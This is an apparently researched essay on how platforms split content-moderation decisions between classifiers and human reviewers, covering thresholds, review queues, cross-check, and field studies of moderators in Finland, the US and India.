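# How human moderators and automated classifiers work together: field research on content moderation and its lessons for generative AI

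## How platforms divide decisions between software and people

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a set of rules, then removing posts that break them, covering them with a warning screen, ranking them lower in the feed or penalizing the account. Large platforms do this with a mixture of software and paid staff. Researchers call the paid staff's work commercial content moderation, and much of it happens at outsourcing firms under contract to the platforms. *Inside content moderation*, by Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, describes the usual split, in which algorithms sort the posts and handle the routine steps, while people review the unclear or sensitive cases. Many of these moderators work in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, under guidelines that come largely from the Global North.

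Platforms split decisions between software and people because of the volume of posts. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is roughly 133,000 posts per reviewer per day, including weekends, so people can review only a small fraction. Software selects that fraction, and its settings therefore shape the human decisions as well as the automatic ones.

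### One post through the pipeline

When a user uploads an image, an early check looks for copies of banned items. The platform computes a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes little when someone re-saves or slightly alters the file, and compares it with a matching bank, which stores the fingerprints of banned items. If the fingerprint matches, the system acts automatically. It is hard to decide how close a match must be. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading health headline, a screenshot of the same headline with a menu bar on top, and a third image in which two small word changes make the headline true. If the system accepts loose matches, it removes the true version, but if it requires close ones, it misses the screenshot. A wrong entry in the bank is worse, because the system repeats the mistake on every copy.

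The photograph matches nothing, so it goes on to the classifiers. A classifier is software that scores how likely an item is to break a given rule, and a platform runs many of them, for nudity, hate speech, graphic violence and other violations. At Meta, a model produces the score, and a separate enforcement system deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a person if the score is above the threshold for that step. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the system may remove a post it rates as almost certain to break a rule, and it ranks less certain cases for human review. This requires at least two thresholds. The system removes posts above the upper one, sends posts between the two to people, and leaves up posts below the lower one unless a user reports them.

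The split between software and people varies widely between platforms and between rules. Meta's *How technology detects violations* attributes most of the company's removals to automation. At X, human moderators were involved in 99.75% of more than two million removals for hate speech, according to 2024 company figures cited in *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Differences between rules are visible at Bluesky, a smaller network that publishes its moderation log. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) measured how long each label took to appear in 2025 and found a median of 7.1 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude". The researchers interpret the delay as a sign of human involvement, which is reasonable, though a label may also come late because nobody reported the post sooner.

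Our photograph scores in the middle and goes into a review queue, the ordered list of items waiting for a human decision. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Facebook engineers, describes how these queues work. Each review task is called a "job" and starts with a user's report, a classifier's flag or an earlier job, so one post can generate several. The system sorts jobs into queues by language, region and suspected violation. Within a queue, Meta ranks posts by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule, and the order can change while a post waits.

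Eventually a reviewer opens the job and clears the post, acts on it or passes it to someone else. This can take a few seconds or many minutes, and daily targets often push reviewers to decide quickly. In a quality audit, an auditor later decides a sample of the reviewer's cases again. The reviewer's accuracy score is the share of audited decisions that match the auditor's. Because the score measures agreement, a decision still counts as accurate if both people misread a rule in the same way.

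Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority, expertise or information, and at Meta it also changes which rules apply. The Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its content decisions, examined this in its December 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*. Certain rules, such as the one on violent threats against law enforcement officials, need context that only specialist teams may consider, as does the "newsworthiness" exception, which lets a rule-breaking post stay up in the public interest. An ordinary reviewer may therefore see a post that qualifies for an exception but lack the power to apply it.

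If the platform removes the photograph, its owner can usually appeal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists extreme safety concerns as an exception. Its count of restored posts includes both those restored after an appeal and those restored because Meta found the error itself.

Reviewers' decisions also become labels, the examples engineers use to train the next classifier. Meta uses every reviewer decision this way. A hurried or idiosyncratic reading of a rule can therefore affect how the software classifies later posts. Inconsistent labels also make classifiers look better than they are. Park and colleagues cite a reanalysis of a well-known test of toxic-comment detection, in which a model had scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.73 once the researchers accounted for annotators who contradicted themselves.

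### Rare violations and crowded queues

A hypothetical example shows why thresholds are hard to set. If a platform gets 100 million posts a day and 0.1% of them break a rule, there are 100,000 violations and 99.9 million permitted posts each day.

A classifier produces a false positive when it flags a permitted post and a false negative when it misses a violation. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the classifier flags. On a platform with 99.9 million permitted posts, even a false-positive rate of 1% means that the classifier wrongly flags 999,000 of them.

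| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Violations flagged | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Permitted posts flagged | 999,000 | 99,900 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 38% |
| Violations missed | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Reviewers needed, at 400 decisions a day each | about 2,720 | 400 |

With the looser threshold, eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. This happens even though the classifier is working properly, because violations are so rare that a small error rate on permitted posts produces more false flags than correct ones. Automatic removal at this setting would take down nearly a million permitted posts a day, so people have to check the flags, which makes the last row of the table the most important.

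Suppose the platform has 1,000 reviewers who together can make 400,000 decisions a day and, as a generous assumption, never err. The stricter threshold sends them 159,900 posts, and they find all 60,000 violations in that set. The looser one sends them 1,089,000. If they review those posts in random order, they get through 37% of them and find about 33,000 violations, far fewer than with the stricter threshold. If they review the highest-scoring posts first, they finish the 159,900 most suspicious and spend the rest of the day on the remainder, finding about 68,000 violations or more. In either case, the number of reviewers limits how many violations the platform finds, and the total falls short of the classifier's 90% recall.

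Real queues also develop long delays before reviewers' time is fully used. Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving one queue to a review site in Texas. The move raised the site's workload by about 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, with 1,660 hours of reviewer time available. The average time from a job's arrival to its decision rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds. When reviewers are busy 99.6% of the time, they have almost no spare time to absorb a burst of jobs, so each burst delays the jobs behind it.

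The invented violation rate is close to real ones. Facebook estimated that hate speech made up 0.10 to 0.11% of content views in the third quarter of 2020. For Twitter, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to annotate 540,000 tweets from 21 September 2022 for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They put the hateful share at 0.29%. No threshold on any classifier they tried gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, reached high recall only at very low precision. Many of the false alarms were crude or aggressive tweets that did not attack a protected group.

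The same classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores, which works out to roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 in the whole stream. Tonneau and colleagues then simulated reviewers working from the top of the list. With the moderator numbers that Twitter had reported, they estimated that review would prevent 24.5% of users' exposure to hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. They conclude that hate speech persists more because of spending choices than because of technical limits. They assumed a wage of 20 dollars an hour, adjusted for purchasing power, and a more laborious review process than platforms probably use, so their cost estimate is more likely too high than too low.

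### Two ways of combining checks

Engineers use the term "layered safeguard" for a set of checks, by software or people, in which one check may catch what another misses. Whether the safeguard catches those misses depends on how the platform combines the results of the checks.

A platform can remove a post only if both the classifier and a human reviewer judge it a violation. With the looser threshold and a reviewer who removes 90% of the violations and 5% of the permitted posts they see, this rule removes 81,000 violations and about 50,000 permitted posts. Wrongful removals fall from 999,000 to that 50,000, while missed violations rise from 10,000 to 19,000. The platform could instead remove a post if either the classifier or the reviewer judges it a violation. If the same reviewer could read all 100 million posts, this rule would miss only 1,000 violations but remove 5.9 million permitted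 posts.

Platforms use both the either-suffices and the both-must-agree principles. Detection mostly works on the first, since a fingerprint match, a classifier score or a user's report can each put a post at risk of removal. Platforms apply the second when they require a reviewer to confirm a flag before removing a post.

The arithmetic assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, but there is reason to doubt this when the reviewer can see the flag. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five people reviewed AI-generated product advertisements with the software's findings on screen. They accepted 75% of its findings about products, although only 46% of such findings were right when people labelled the material blind. This was a small exercise inside one company, and it covered advertisements rather than hate speech. But if moderators defer to flags to a similar degree,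 the 5% in the example above is far too optimistic. At 50%, wrongful removals would return to half a million a day.

Meta's cross-check programme applies the both-must-agree principle in nearly its most extreme form. When a post by a listed politician, publisher, celebrity or business partner was found to violate the rules, it stayed up while it went through further review. Oversight Board members counted up to five successive reviews, and a single reviewer who found no violation could end the process and leave the post up. This design protects against wrongful removal but slows decisions. The average decision took more than five days, and about 12 days for posts from the United States, long after most of a post's eventual viewers have seen it.

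A second branch of cross-check covered ordinary users' posts that an algorithm had flagged as likely moderation mistakes. Reviewers there reversed 70 to 80% of the original findings. Because the algorithm selected posts for likely errors, this figure is not an estimate of Meta's general error rate, but it does show that a second review was worthwhile. Many posts never got one. If reviewers did not reach a post within two to four days, it dropped out of the queue and Meta carried out the original decision.

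Majority voting falls between the two principles. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes a tool called Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case to more reviewers until most of them agree. It requires more reviews for posts that have many views or could do serious harm. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right 97% of the time. But this takes two or three times as much labour as a single review, and reviewers' time is limited.

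### Deciding what people get to see

Computer scientists study this allocation problem under the name "learning to defer". *AI, Meet Human* (2024) defines it as training a system to determine which cases the AI can predict accurately and which are better left to people. Much of that literature treats human review as available for a fixed penalty per case. Lykouris and Weng also model the queue of posts waiting for review. In their model, the platform decides whether to keep or remove a new post for now, whether to send it to human review, and which waiting post a free reviewer should take next.

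They find two faults with the fixed thresholds described above. First, a middling score is a poor guide to where a reviewer would help most. Some kinds of post are harmless on average but vary widely, and reviewing one of those can be more useful than reviewing a predictable borderline case. Second, fixed thresholds don't adjust to the state of the queue, so reviewers are overloaded at busy times and underused at quiet ones.

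Their replacement compares two losses. Let *c* be the harm a post does in each period it stays up, negative if the post is benign. The software sees only the post's type *k*, while a reviewer sees *c* itself. Without review, the platform either keeps the post and risks the harm, or removes it and risks losing something of value. The smaller of these two expected losses is

$$r_k = \min\big(\mathbb{E}[\max(c,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(-c,0)]\big).$$

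If posts of that type attract views for $\ell_k$ periods and $Q_k$ of them are already waiting, the rule is to admit the new post when

$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ \ge\ Q_k,$$

where $\beta$ sets how heavily a mistake weighs against a delay. As the queue grows, a post has to be more uncertain, or longer-lived, to get in. Lykouris and Weng prove that the loss from this rule, measured against an idealised benchmark with the same staff, grows with the square root of the longest post lifetime. Relying on software alone, or sending everything to people, can make it grow in direct proportion.

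The classifier learns only from posts that people have reviewed, and its own output determines which posts those are. One simulation had two types of post, one harmful half the time and the other 95% of the time. An otherwise sensible learning rule never sent a post of the second type to a reviewer, because the queue for the first type was always longer, so the system never learned that the second type was harmful. The remedy is to reserve a little reviewer time for posts whose labels would most improve the classifier, even when other posts look more urgent.

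These models assume that reviewers are always right. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), a newer treatment of thresholds and review budgets, makes the same assumption and leaves reviewer error to future work. This is a convenient but large simplification. When Park and colleagues asked 80 people to moderate comments for a fictional news site, accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.80. The participants were not professionals, but professionals work faster and under more pressure, and the models don't describe how they reach their decisions.

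### What the published figures leave out

Platforms do publish statistics. Meta's reports cover prevalence (the share of views that go to violating content), the number of posts acted on, appeals, restorations and, since the third quarter of 2025, overall precision. Social Media Today quotes the first precision results: more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, and less than 0.1% of all content was removed by mistake. The last figure could still mean a large number of mistakes, because it is a share of everything posted, which is hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million.

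Another common figure is the proactive rate, the share of the posts a company acted on that it found before any user reported them. Facebook put this at about 95% for hate speech in late 2020, but leaked internal documents cited by Tonneau and colleagues indicate that it removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021. These figures are compatible because the proactive rate leaves out posts that nobody found, so it can be high even when recall is low. Bluesky's open log allowed outsiders to estimate both how accurate its labels were and how much harmful content they missed. Singh and colleagues agreed with 83.7% of the labels they checked, but in a random sample of posts they found 4.5 times as much harmful content as the service had labelled.

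Even complete statistics would only count outcomes. They would not record what reviewers do when a rule does not fit a post, whether the score on the screen influences their decisions, who has the standing to get a bad rule changed, or how a year of this work affects someone. Researchers have had to study these questions directly. Ethnographers observe review floors and training rooms, where they can watch people work around the official procedure, though usually at one site and with the employer's permission. Interviews reach workers whom no company would let a visitor meet, but they rely on memory and on those willing to talk. Clinicians measure depression or post-traumatic stress with standard questionnaires and diagnoses, which give firmer numbers than interviews but seldom include a measurement from before the job began.

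Outsiders can also test the system by examining its outputs. In an audit, they sample posts and compare the platform's decisions with independent judgements, as in the audits of Twitter and Bluesky. In a natural experiment, they study what happens when an outside event changes one part of the system while much of the rest continues, as when the pandemic emptied review offices in 2020.

Leaks and lawsuits reveal information that companies would rather keep private. The public learned how cross-check worked from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021. When Oversight Board members followed up with 74 questions, Meta fully answered 58, and some of the answers took months. Court cases can make contracts, internal messages and medical reports public. But the parties choose what to present, and a claim in a filing remains an allegation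 until a court has tested it.

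## The first ethnographies and the question of who may change the rules

A moderator who doubts a decision about one post can usually escalate it. If the rule itself is bad, escalation may fix that post, but the rule will still affect later ones. Someone has to take the objection to the people who write the rules, or to the engineers who tune the classifier, and those people have to be willing to act on it. The first researchers to interview moderators were mostly interested in working conditions, but their interviews also show that some workplaces gave moderators much more say than others.

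### Getting moderators to talk

Sarah T. Roberts's doctoral thesis, *Behind the Screen* (2014), was among the first academic studies of content moderators' work. Roberts had learned that the job existed from a 2010 *New York Times* article about an Iowa outsourcing firm whose hourly staff screened uploads for large websites. Between June 2012 and January 2013 she interviewed seven people. Three worked at a social media company in Silicon Valley, two at a digital news company on the US East Coast, and two at a Canadian firm that moderated for other companies and had staff around the world.

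Finding even seven was hard because moderators sign non-disclosure agreements that forbid them to discuss the work. Several of those who talked to Roberts were breaking theirs and risked being fired. They spoke from home, and she removed the names of workers and companies. She also wrote to firms directly. The chief operations officer of the Canadian firm, a former moderator, gave her an interview and a list of contacts, and she interviewed one more person from that list. But when a reporter from NPR, the American public radio network, asked major technology firms in 2013 for interviews with their in-house moderators, all of them refused.

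The sample therefore consists of people willing to take a risk, who may be unhappier than their colleagues, and people a manager was happy to put forward, who may be more content. Some moderators told Roberts that the work did them no harm and then described ways it plainly had, so she did not take every answer at face value. She acknowledges that nearly everyone she could reach was Western and English-speaking, and that she had no one from the overseas call centres or the online piecework sites. Seven interviews are enough to establish that something happens in this industry, but too few to establish how often.

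These early studies also date from a time when software could filter words and match known images but do little else, so people made most of the decisions. The 2010 article describes staff at another firm reviewing pages of 300 images each, with all user information removed, and flagging anything pornographic, violent, illegal in some country or against a client's rules. Moderators who thought a decision was wrong in those years were usually disputing a written rule rather than a classifier's score.

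At the Silicon Valley company, moderators applied detailed internal rules that the public never saw, and they met regularly with the staff who wrote them. One moderator objected repeatedly that the rules did not treat blackface as hate speech by default. The policy staff listened, disagreed and kept the rule. He had more regular access to policy staff than many moderators get, but it gave him no influence over the outcome.

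Employers kept the work secret to protect the brand. As a side effect, users could not object to internal rules they had never seen, and the moderators who had seen them could not discuss them outside the company.

Moderators' low status made it even harder for them to object. The image screeners in the newspaper article earned 8 to 12 dollars an hour. Outsourcing firms advertised their workers' cultural knowledge. The Iowa firm's slogan was "Outsource to Iowa, not India", and firms in the Philippines promised staff familiar with American English and popular culture. Clients were paying for judgement, but Roberts points out that moderators often had to apply norms that were foreign to them. A worker hired to reproduce a client's norms is badly placed to tell the client that those norms are wrong. The Western moderators Roberts interviewed were also frequently dismissive of their counterparts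 in the Philippines.

By the time of *Behind the Screen*, the 2019 book that grew out of the thesis, more than 100,000 people worked as commercial moderators, and their job had come to include training AI systems. Moderators' objections become more valuable as software takes over the routine cases, because they mainly see the posts that a rule fits badly and are the first to find out what is wrong with it.

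### Software that learns from moderators

Researchers at the University of Helsinki followed Finnish moderators in 2018 and 2019, while their employers were introducing this kind of software. The project's final report (Ruckenstein, Turunen and colleagues, 2020, in *Unohda median murros*, "Forget the media upheaval") describes interviews and a workshop with 13 people from media companies and moderation firms in the Helsinki area. Participants were grateful that somebody had brought moderators together to discuss work that is important but rarely talked about.

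The project's main article on the subject, *Re-humanizing the platform*, contrasts a "logic of choice" with a "logic of care", terms the philosopher Annemarie Mol developed in a study of how people live with diabetes. Under the logic of choice, a person picks from a fixed set of options, and each pick stands alone. Under the logic of care, people keep attending to a situation, trying things and adjusting to the results. In moderation, the logic of choice means deciding separately whether each post stays or goes, while the logic of care means looking after a discussion. For example, a moderator might leave a rude comment up and post a reminder to stay on topic, or close a thread for the night because it is about to turn nasty, even though no single comment breaks a rule.

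The moderators wanted software to take over routine removals so that they would have more time for the discussions themselves. Ruckenstein and colleagues conclude that machines free people for other work when they function well, but make people resemble algorithms when they function badly. A moderator who spends the day confirming or reversing a program's decisions is working under the logic of choice.

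Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, began using an AI moderator in May 2018. That October, *Try to inject hate speech, AI will weed it out*, by the Yle journalist Björksten (2018), reported that online discussion had already improved. In January 2020 Yle announced that its news department would drop the system, saying that only the human eye could make out the tone of a discussion.

Suomi24, one of Finland's largest forums, kept its moderation software. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi (2020), in *Automating Society Report 2020*, explain how it worked. The supplier, Utopia Analytics, trained a model on the forum's past removal decisions. The model accepted or rejected the roughly 315,000 comments the forum received each month, but it could pass a comment to a human moderator if the comment was borderline or unlike anything in the training data. The moderator's decision was then added to that data.

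A Suomi24 moderator who disagreed with the classifier could therefore change it without asking anyone, since each correction would influence later versions. But some mistakes might never reach a person who could correct them, as in Lykouris and Weng's simulation. Training data made up of removals also leaves out the work that the logic of care describes, such as posting a well-timed reminder or closing a thread.

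It can also be hard to tell what has gone wrong. Soon after the launch, messages began to vanish from Suomi24, apparently at random. Users blamed the AI, and some suspected an attack on free speech. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi think the more probable cause was ordinary bugs in the forum's own systems, which retraining the model would not have fixed. The Suomi24 team restored messages and explained to users how it divided the work between people and software. A moderator who saw only a list of wrongly removed messages could easily have misdiagnosed the fault and reported it to the wrong team.

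These were local services in a small language, and the workshop drew only on the capital region. Moderators could probably reach the person responsible for the site more directly than at a global platform, so the Finnish findings may be somewhat optimistic.

### A team that wrote its own rules

Moderators had much more say at a chat service that Roberts, Wood and Eadon call FanBase in *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything* (2023). Over one week in late 2020, the researchers interviewed 19 of the company's roughly 40 trust and safety staff, who deal with abuse and rule-breaking.

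FanBase consisted of millions of chat rooms and had about 10 million active users a month. Members of each room set and enforced their own standards, while the paid team monitored volatile rooms and answered reports from users. Established moderators had to handle 500 reports a week, or about five minutes per report in a 40-hour week. They could opt out of kinds of material they did not want to see. New staff had 60 days of classes and shadowing, and after six months they chose a specialism, such as extremism or cybercrime.

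The workflows the moderators described started with a user's report, in a category the user had chosen, rather than with a classifier's score. Their tools were simple. An "admin mode" showed the reported message's context and the data attached to it, and a virus checker tested suspicious links. For harder cases, moderators asked questions in a shared chat room and went to their managers' office hours. Before deleting a very large room, they had to get a colleague's agreement in a channel for second opinions. This again applied the both-must-agree principle, but here the second judgment came from a colleague who could explain it.

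According to one specialist, Amir Bahar (the names are pseudonyms), the trust and safety team made the rules rather than the company. The head of policy, a lawyer, wanted moderators to think of themselves as federal judges, who decide individual cases but can also strike down a bad law.

Around the time of the interviews, right-wing rooms were spreading false claims that the 2020 US presidential election had been stolen, and FanBase had no settled policy on misinformation. The whole team, including the newest analysts, debated whether to act against individual users or entire rooms, and how severely. Most of them leaned left, and one analyst argued that they were overcompensating by going easy on these rooms to avoid looking biased. They also considered whether their politics were making them too emotional about the issue. After an hour or two they had not really reached a conclusion, and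 the analyst thought they had ended up warning some users. Roberts and colleagues describe this as a first attempt at a company-wide policy. The debate gave frontline staff real influence, but it was a slow way to make a rule, and few companies would tolerate it for every new problem.

The strongest influence on the team's decisions was a violent white-supremacist event that far-right extremists had used FanBase to plan a few years earlier. Press coverage had tied the company's name to the event, and FanBase set up an anti-extremism team in response. Moderators said the event still affected how they weighed decisions. Bahar thought it better to be a little too strict than to be too lenient, have someone die and see FanBase in the newspaper. In effect, the moderators had lowered their own threshold for removing content. Some users complained that the team was too quick to act, but no one counted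 the extra removals, and the number can't be determined from interviews.

Most of the 19 could not have compared the company before and after the event, either. Ten had been there for seven months or less, and only four for more than two and a half years. The others knew the event mainly as a story, which the anti-extremism team's leader said came up often. So when moderators have a say in the rules, one terrible case may count for more than thousands of ordinary ones, even among people who joined long afterwards.

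The arrangement also depended on the size of the team. Bahar remembered when ten people could sit in a circle, talk for 10 or 20 minutes and leave with a shared understanding, without writing anything down. When the pandemic brought a rush of new users, the team grew from 23 people to 40. Informal agreement stopped working, and FanBase created a formal policy team to standardize decisions.

Moderators at FanBase earned an average of 90,000 dollars a year, which was high for moderation but less than the engineers earned, and some resented the gap. A former analyst who had moved to the policy team said engineers could sit in on moderation as often as they liked, but did not understand the issues in the same way because they did not do it every day. Moderators had a role in writing policy but less of a connection to the people who built the software. The moderators were all based in the United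 States, and the interviews covered a single company during an unusual year.

### Where objections get stuck

Most large platforms are organized very differently from FanBase. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held six online workshops in June and July 2022 and asked 33 professionals what stands in the way of good moderation. They included a former Twitter vice president, product managers, data scientists, academics and campaigners. Nine had been moderators, paid or unpaid. Participants listed obstacles and voted on the most important. In pairs, they mapped how moderation currently works, redrew the map as if money and technology were no constraint, and then discussed what could be achieved in one, five and ten years.

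Access was still a problem ten years after the first interviews. Blackwell, who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, at first approached only industry people she already knew, because taking part could put their jobs at risk. Eleven of the 17 anonymous participants were full-time employees of major technology companies, compared with one of the 16 named participants. Roberts was one of the named participants, so the workshops are not fully independent of the earlier research.

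Some objections go unresolved because moderators see steps derived from a policy rather than the policy itself, which one researcher called "the gap between policy and protocol". A policy team decides what the company considers harmful, and someone then turns that decision into steps that thousands of reviewers can follow in the same way. The steps may not match what the policy team intended. A moderator who has only the steps can tell that a result is absurd, but not whether the fault is in the policy or in the steps, which different people would have to fix.

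Participants described contractors as cut off from the rest of the company, although contractors see new trends first. Roberts told the workshop that engineers and a product manager typically build a new moderation tool with very little input from the people who will use it. When product staff do visit an outsourcing firm to ask for input, the moderators seem reluctant to speak freely, perhaps because of pressure from their managers. Each moderator also sees so little of the process that the visitors' questions may not make sense to them.

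Even employees who hear the objection have little reason to pursue it. A former Facebook product manager said that performance reviews rewarded launching something new, while working with the outsourcing sites was gruelling, essential and mostly unrewarded. Another participant said that many people on Facebook's safety teams left within a year, taking what they had learned with them. One outside expert had compiled lists of homophobic and transphobic terms in Middle Eastern languages for Facebook, without pay, and never saw the company apply them.

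Complaints about software may also be hard to act on. A researcher at Meta said that there is no single algorithm to examine, that hundreds of models interact in ways people inside the company do not understand, and that nobody can explain why the system made a particular decision. If so, even when a moderator correctly reports a recurring software mistake, there may be no engineer who knows which model to change.

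Participants agreed that executives had far more influence than anyone below them. When drawing the current process, two participants included an input for problems that senior executives' friends had run into. The former Twitter vice president remembered a chief executive deciding, on friends' advice, that users did not need the Block button. Twitter removed it against her advice and restored it about six hours later. A former Facebook employee recalled foreign governments asking the company to take down critics' accounts as "fake". Leadership sometimes told staff to comply even though staff could see that the accounts were genuine. In those cases, escalation gave the decision to people who had more authority but paid less attention to the evidence.

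A data scientist offered an explanation for why moderation budgets stay small. Everyone sees a platform's moderation mistakes at once, but the damage from failing to moderate builds up slowly and is hard to measure, so managers find it easier to justify doing nothing. FanBase fits this explanation, even though its moderators leaned the other way. The violent event had made the harm from doing too little as visible as any wrongful removal, and the company hired people and tightened its rules. On this account, companies fund a response to a moderator's warning only after the harm has been in the news.

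These workshops probably give too gloomy a picture, because they opened with an exercise on obstacles and had no comparable one on what worked. The participants were also mostly Western, white and highly educated. Blackwell notes that workers in more precarious positions were missing, so the evidence about contractors' silence comes largely from people who have visited or managed contractors.

### One bad rule in different workplaces

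In 2019 Facebook removed the page of a Finnish patients' organization, the Psoriasis Association, because it judged a picture of a woman diving too sexual. Ruckenstein and colleagues later held a workshop for the association and two other groups with similar experiences, one of which supports breastfeeding mothers. Suppose a moderator keeps seeing pictures like these and concludes that the nudity rule is wrong.

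At FanBase, that moderator could have raised the problem in the team's chat room and perhaps helped rewrite the rule. At the Silicon Valley company in Roberts's thesis, the moderator could have argued the point at a meeting and lost. On a forum with software like Suomi24's, the moderator could keep approving pictures the model was unsure about, and over time the model would probably let more of them through, even if the written rule stayed the same.

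FanBase's moderators were in-house, comparatively well paid and few in number, and they had time to think, so any of these could explain their influence over the rules. The thesis suggests that meeting the rule-writers is not enough to give moderators influence. The best evidence that size matters separately is that FanBase's informal rule-making broke down as the team grew, even though the staff remained in-house. But all of this rests on what people remembered and chose to tell. None of these researchers tracked whether a moderator's objection changed a rule, so there is no way to estimate how many objections succeed.

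A contractor reviewing for a large platform would probably have the fewest options. The contractor can clear the picture if the protocol leaves room for judgement, but otherwise clearing it will count as an error in an audit.

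## Rules, quotas and software cues among contract moderators in India and the United States

Contract moderators usually have to meet targets for how many posts they review and how often an auditor agrees with their decisions. Approving a harmless picture that the protocol prohibits lowers their agreement rate, and stopping to think about it reduces the number of posts they review. Researchers in India and a reporter in Arizona have described how moderators cope with these targets, including some shortcuts that affect what stays online.

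### From the contract to the daily target

The targets come from a service-level agreement, the part of an outsourcing contract that sets out what the supplier must deliver. Ahmad (2023), in *Who moderates my social media?*, studied these agreements through 35 interviews in India between January and April 2019. They included only nine interviews with moderators, along with six with managers at outsourcing firms and 15 with people from trade unions and civil society organizations. No international platform took part, so the study describes the contracts from the supplier's side.

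Even finding moderators was difficult. In *Within and Without* (2019), a note on the same fieldwork, Ahmad recalls that many potential interviewees did not recognize the term "content moderation". Their employers gave them titles such as "system analyst", "website administrator" or "process executive".

Under a typical outsourcing agreement, the platform writes the moderation policies, takes charge of training, and either supplies the moderation software or sets strict standards for it. The outsourcing firm hires, pays and disciplines the moderators. The agreement measures the firm's work mostly by volume and time, and the firm uses these measures to set a monthly target for each moderator. The target depends on the queue, the content format and the team size. A moderator who misses it is first warned, then moved to simpler work, and finally given one to three months' notice of dismissal,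 without the usual wages.

The manager who enforces the target therefore has little power over the rules that make the target hard to meet. Platform staff have that power, but according to Ahmad they played no part in disputes between moderators and their employers.

A moderator's authority depends on the contract. Some moderators can delete posts and ban users. Others only tag a flagged post with the policy it seems to break, and a quality analyst or team leader makes the final decision. Emergencies had a separate route. One moderator of live streams, for example, could escalate a suicide attempt to an office in California, which would alert the local authorities within 24 hours. Ahmad's dissertation, *Ground Control* (2023), adds more interviews, a survey with 99 responses and three participant observations. It concludes that technology firms control the outsourced work directly and leave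 moderators little discretion.

### Shortcuts under a quota

In *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) studied how moderators make decisions under these conditions by interviewing 16 moderators in India and watching some of them work over a shared screen. In their account, moderators recognize familiar patterns, rely on their own perceptions and colleagues' knowledge, and look for the most efficient way to complete the task. They call the resulting decisions "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven". A moderator settles on a reading that seems good enough to act on, and another moderator may have treated a similar post differently.

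According to *Judgement call* (2025), the University of Queensland's summary of the research, moderators routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift. That leaves about 19 seconds per item with no breaks, or 17 with an hour of breaks. Moderators also had to be at least 95% accurate, which allows up to 75 mistakes per shift.

A moderator elsewhere, quoted in IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, described a different load of 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, at 7 to 12 seconds each. But even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds take only three hours and 20 minutes, so either the moderator spent the rest of the shift on something else or one of the figures is wrong. Workload figures from single interviews are best treated as rough.

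Chatterjee and colleagues describe the shortcuts in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), an article for general readers. One moderator they watched, a 28-year-old who reviewed audio for an Indian platform, could remove a post or end a live stream in two steps, but reducing a post's visibility took four. If each step takes three seconds, the longer action uses 12 of her 19 seconds, leaving seven to listen. She skipped items flagged for reduced visibility, so content such as impersonations often stayed up until another moderator dealt with it.

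The university's summary says that moderators on some platforms instead removed such posts altogether because removal was quicker. Skipping a post leaves a violation with its full audience, while removing it penalizes the user more harshly than the policy calls for. Which one happens probably depends on whether the software lets moderators skip, since those who can't skip can only save time by choosing the shorter action. An expert interviewed for *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report that the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, said that moderators could not skip any of their "tickets".

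Either way, the platform gets misleading data. Someone counting completed actions would conclude that few posts deserved reduced visibility. If engineers train a classifier on the decisions, it learns to mark such posts for removal, or it gets no examples of them.

Another moderator reviewed text and images with software that highlighted suspicious words in yellow. Such tools are meant to flag possible violations so that a person can judge them in context, such as whether an offensive word is part of a joke. But her supervisor had told her to remove every highlighted word from the profile, and the researchers watched her do so without considering the context. Even a more careful moderator might not have recognized a joke, because queue software tends to show a post without the conversation around it.

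This moderator accepted the software's findings because she was following an order, whereas the reviewers in the advertising exercise described earlier accepted most of them even though they were free to disagree. Training her to be more sceptical of software would do little good unless her supervisor changed the instruction. A human check of this kind also adds nothing to the classifier, because it catches none of the software's false positives.

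Over time, moderators also reduced long guidelines to a list of dos and don'ts covering violations that were easy to remember and morally clear-cut. This is a sensible response to having 19 seconds, but exceptions are the hardest part of a rule to remember. For example, a policy might ban a slur but allow people to quote it when they report abuse. A moderator who remembers only the ban would remove a post in which someone quotes a message they received in order to complain about it.

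Insecure jobs made the shortcuts more attractive. One freelance moderator's work group received a message that anyone who could not meet the targets was free to leave. Many of the other moderators were new graduates who hoped moderation would get them into the technology industry, and they were unlikely to complain.

Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and the skipping and the yellow words were each seen on one person's screen. The observations are still better evidence than recollections. People usually work more carefully when a researcher is watching, so these moderators probably took at least as many shortcuts when alone.

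### Which rule applies today

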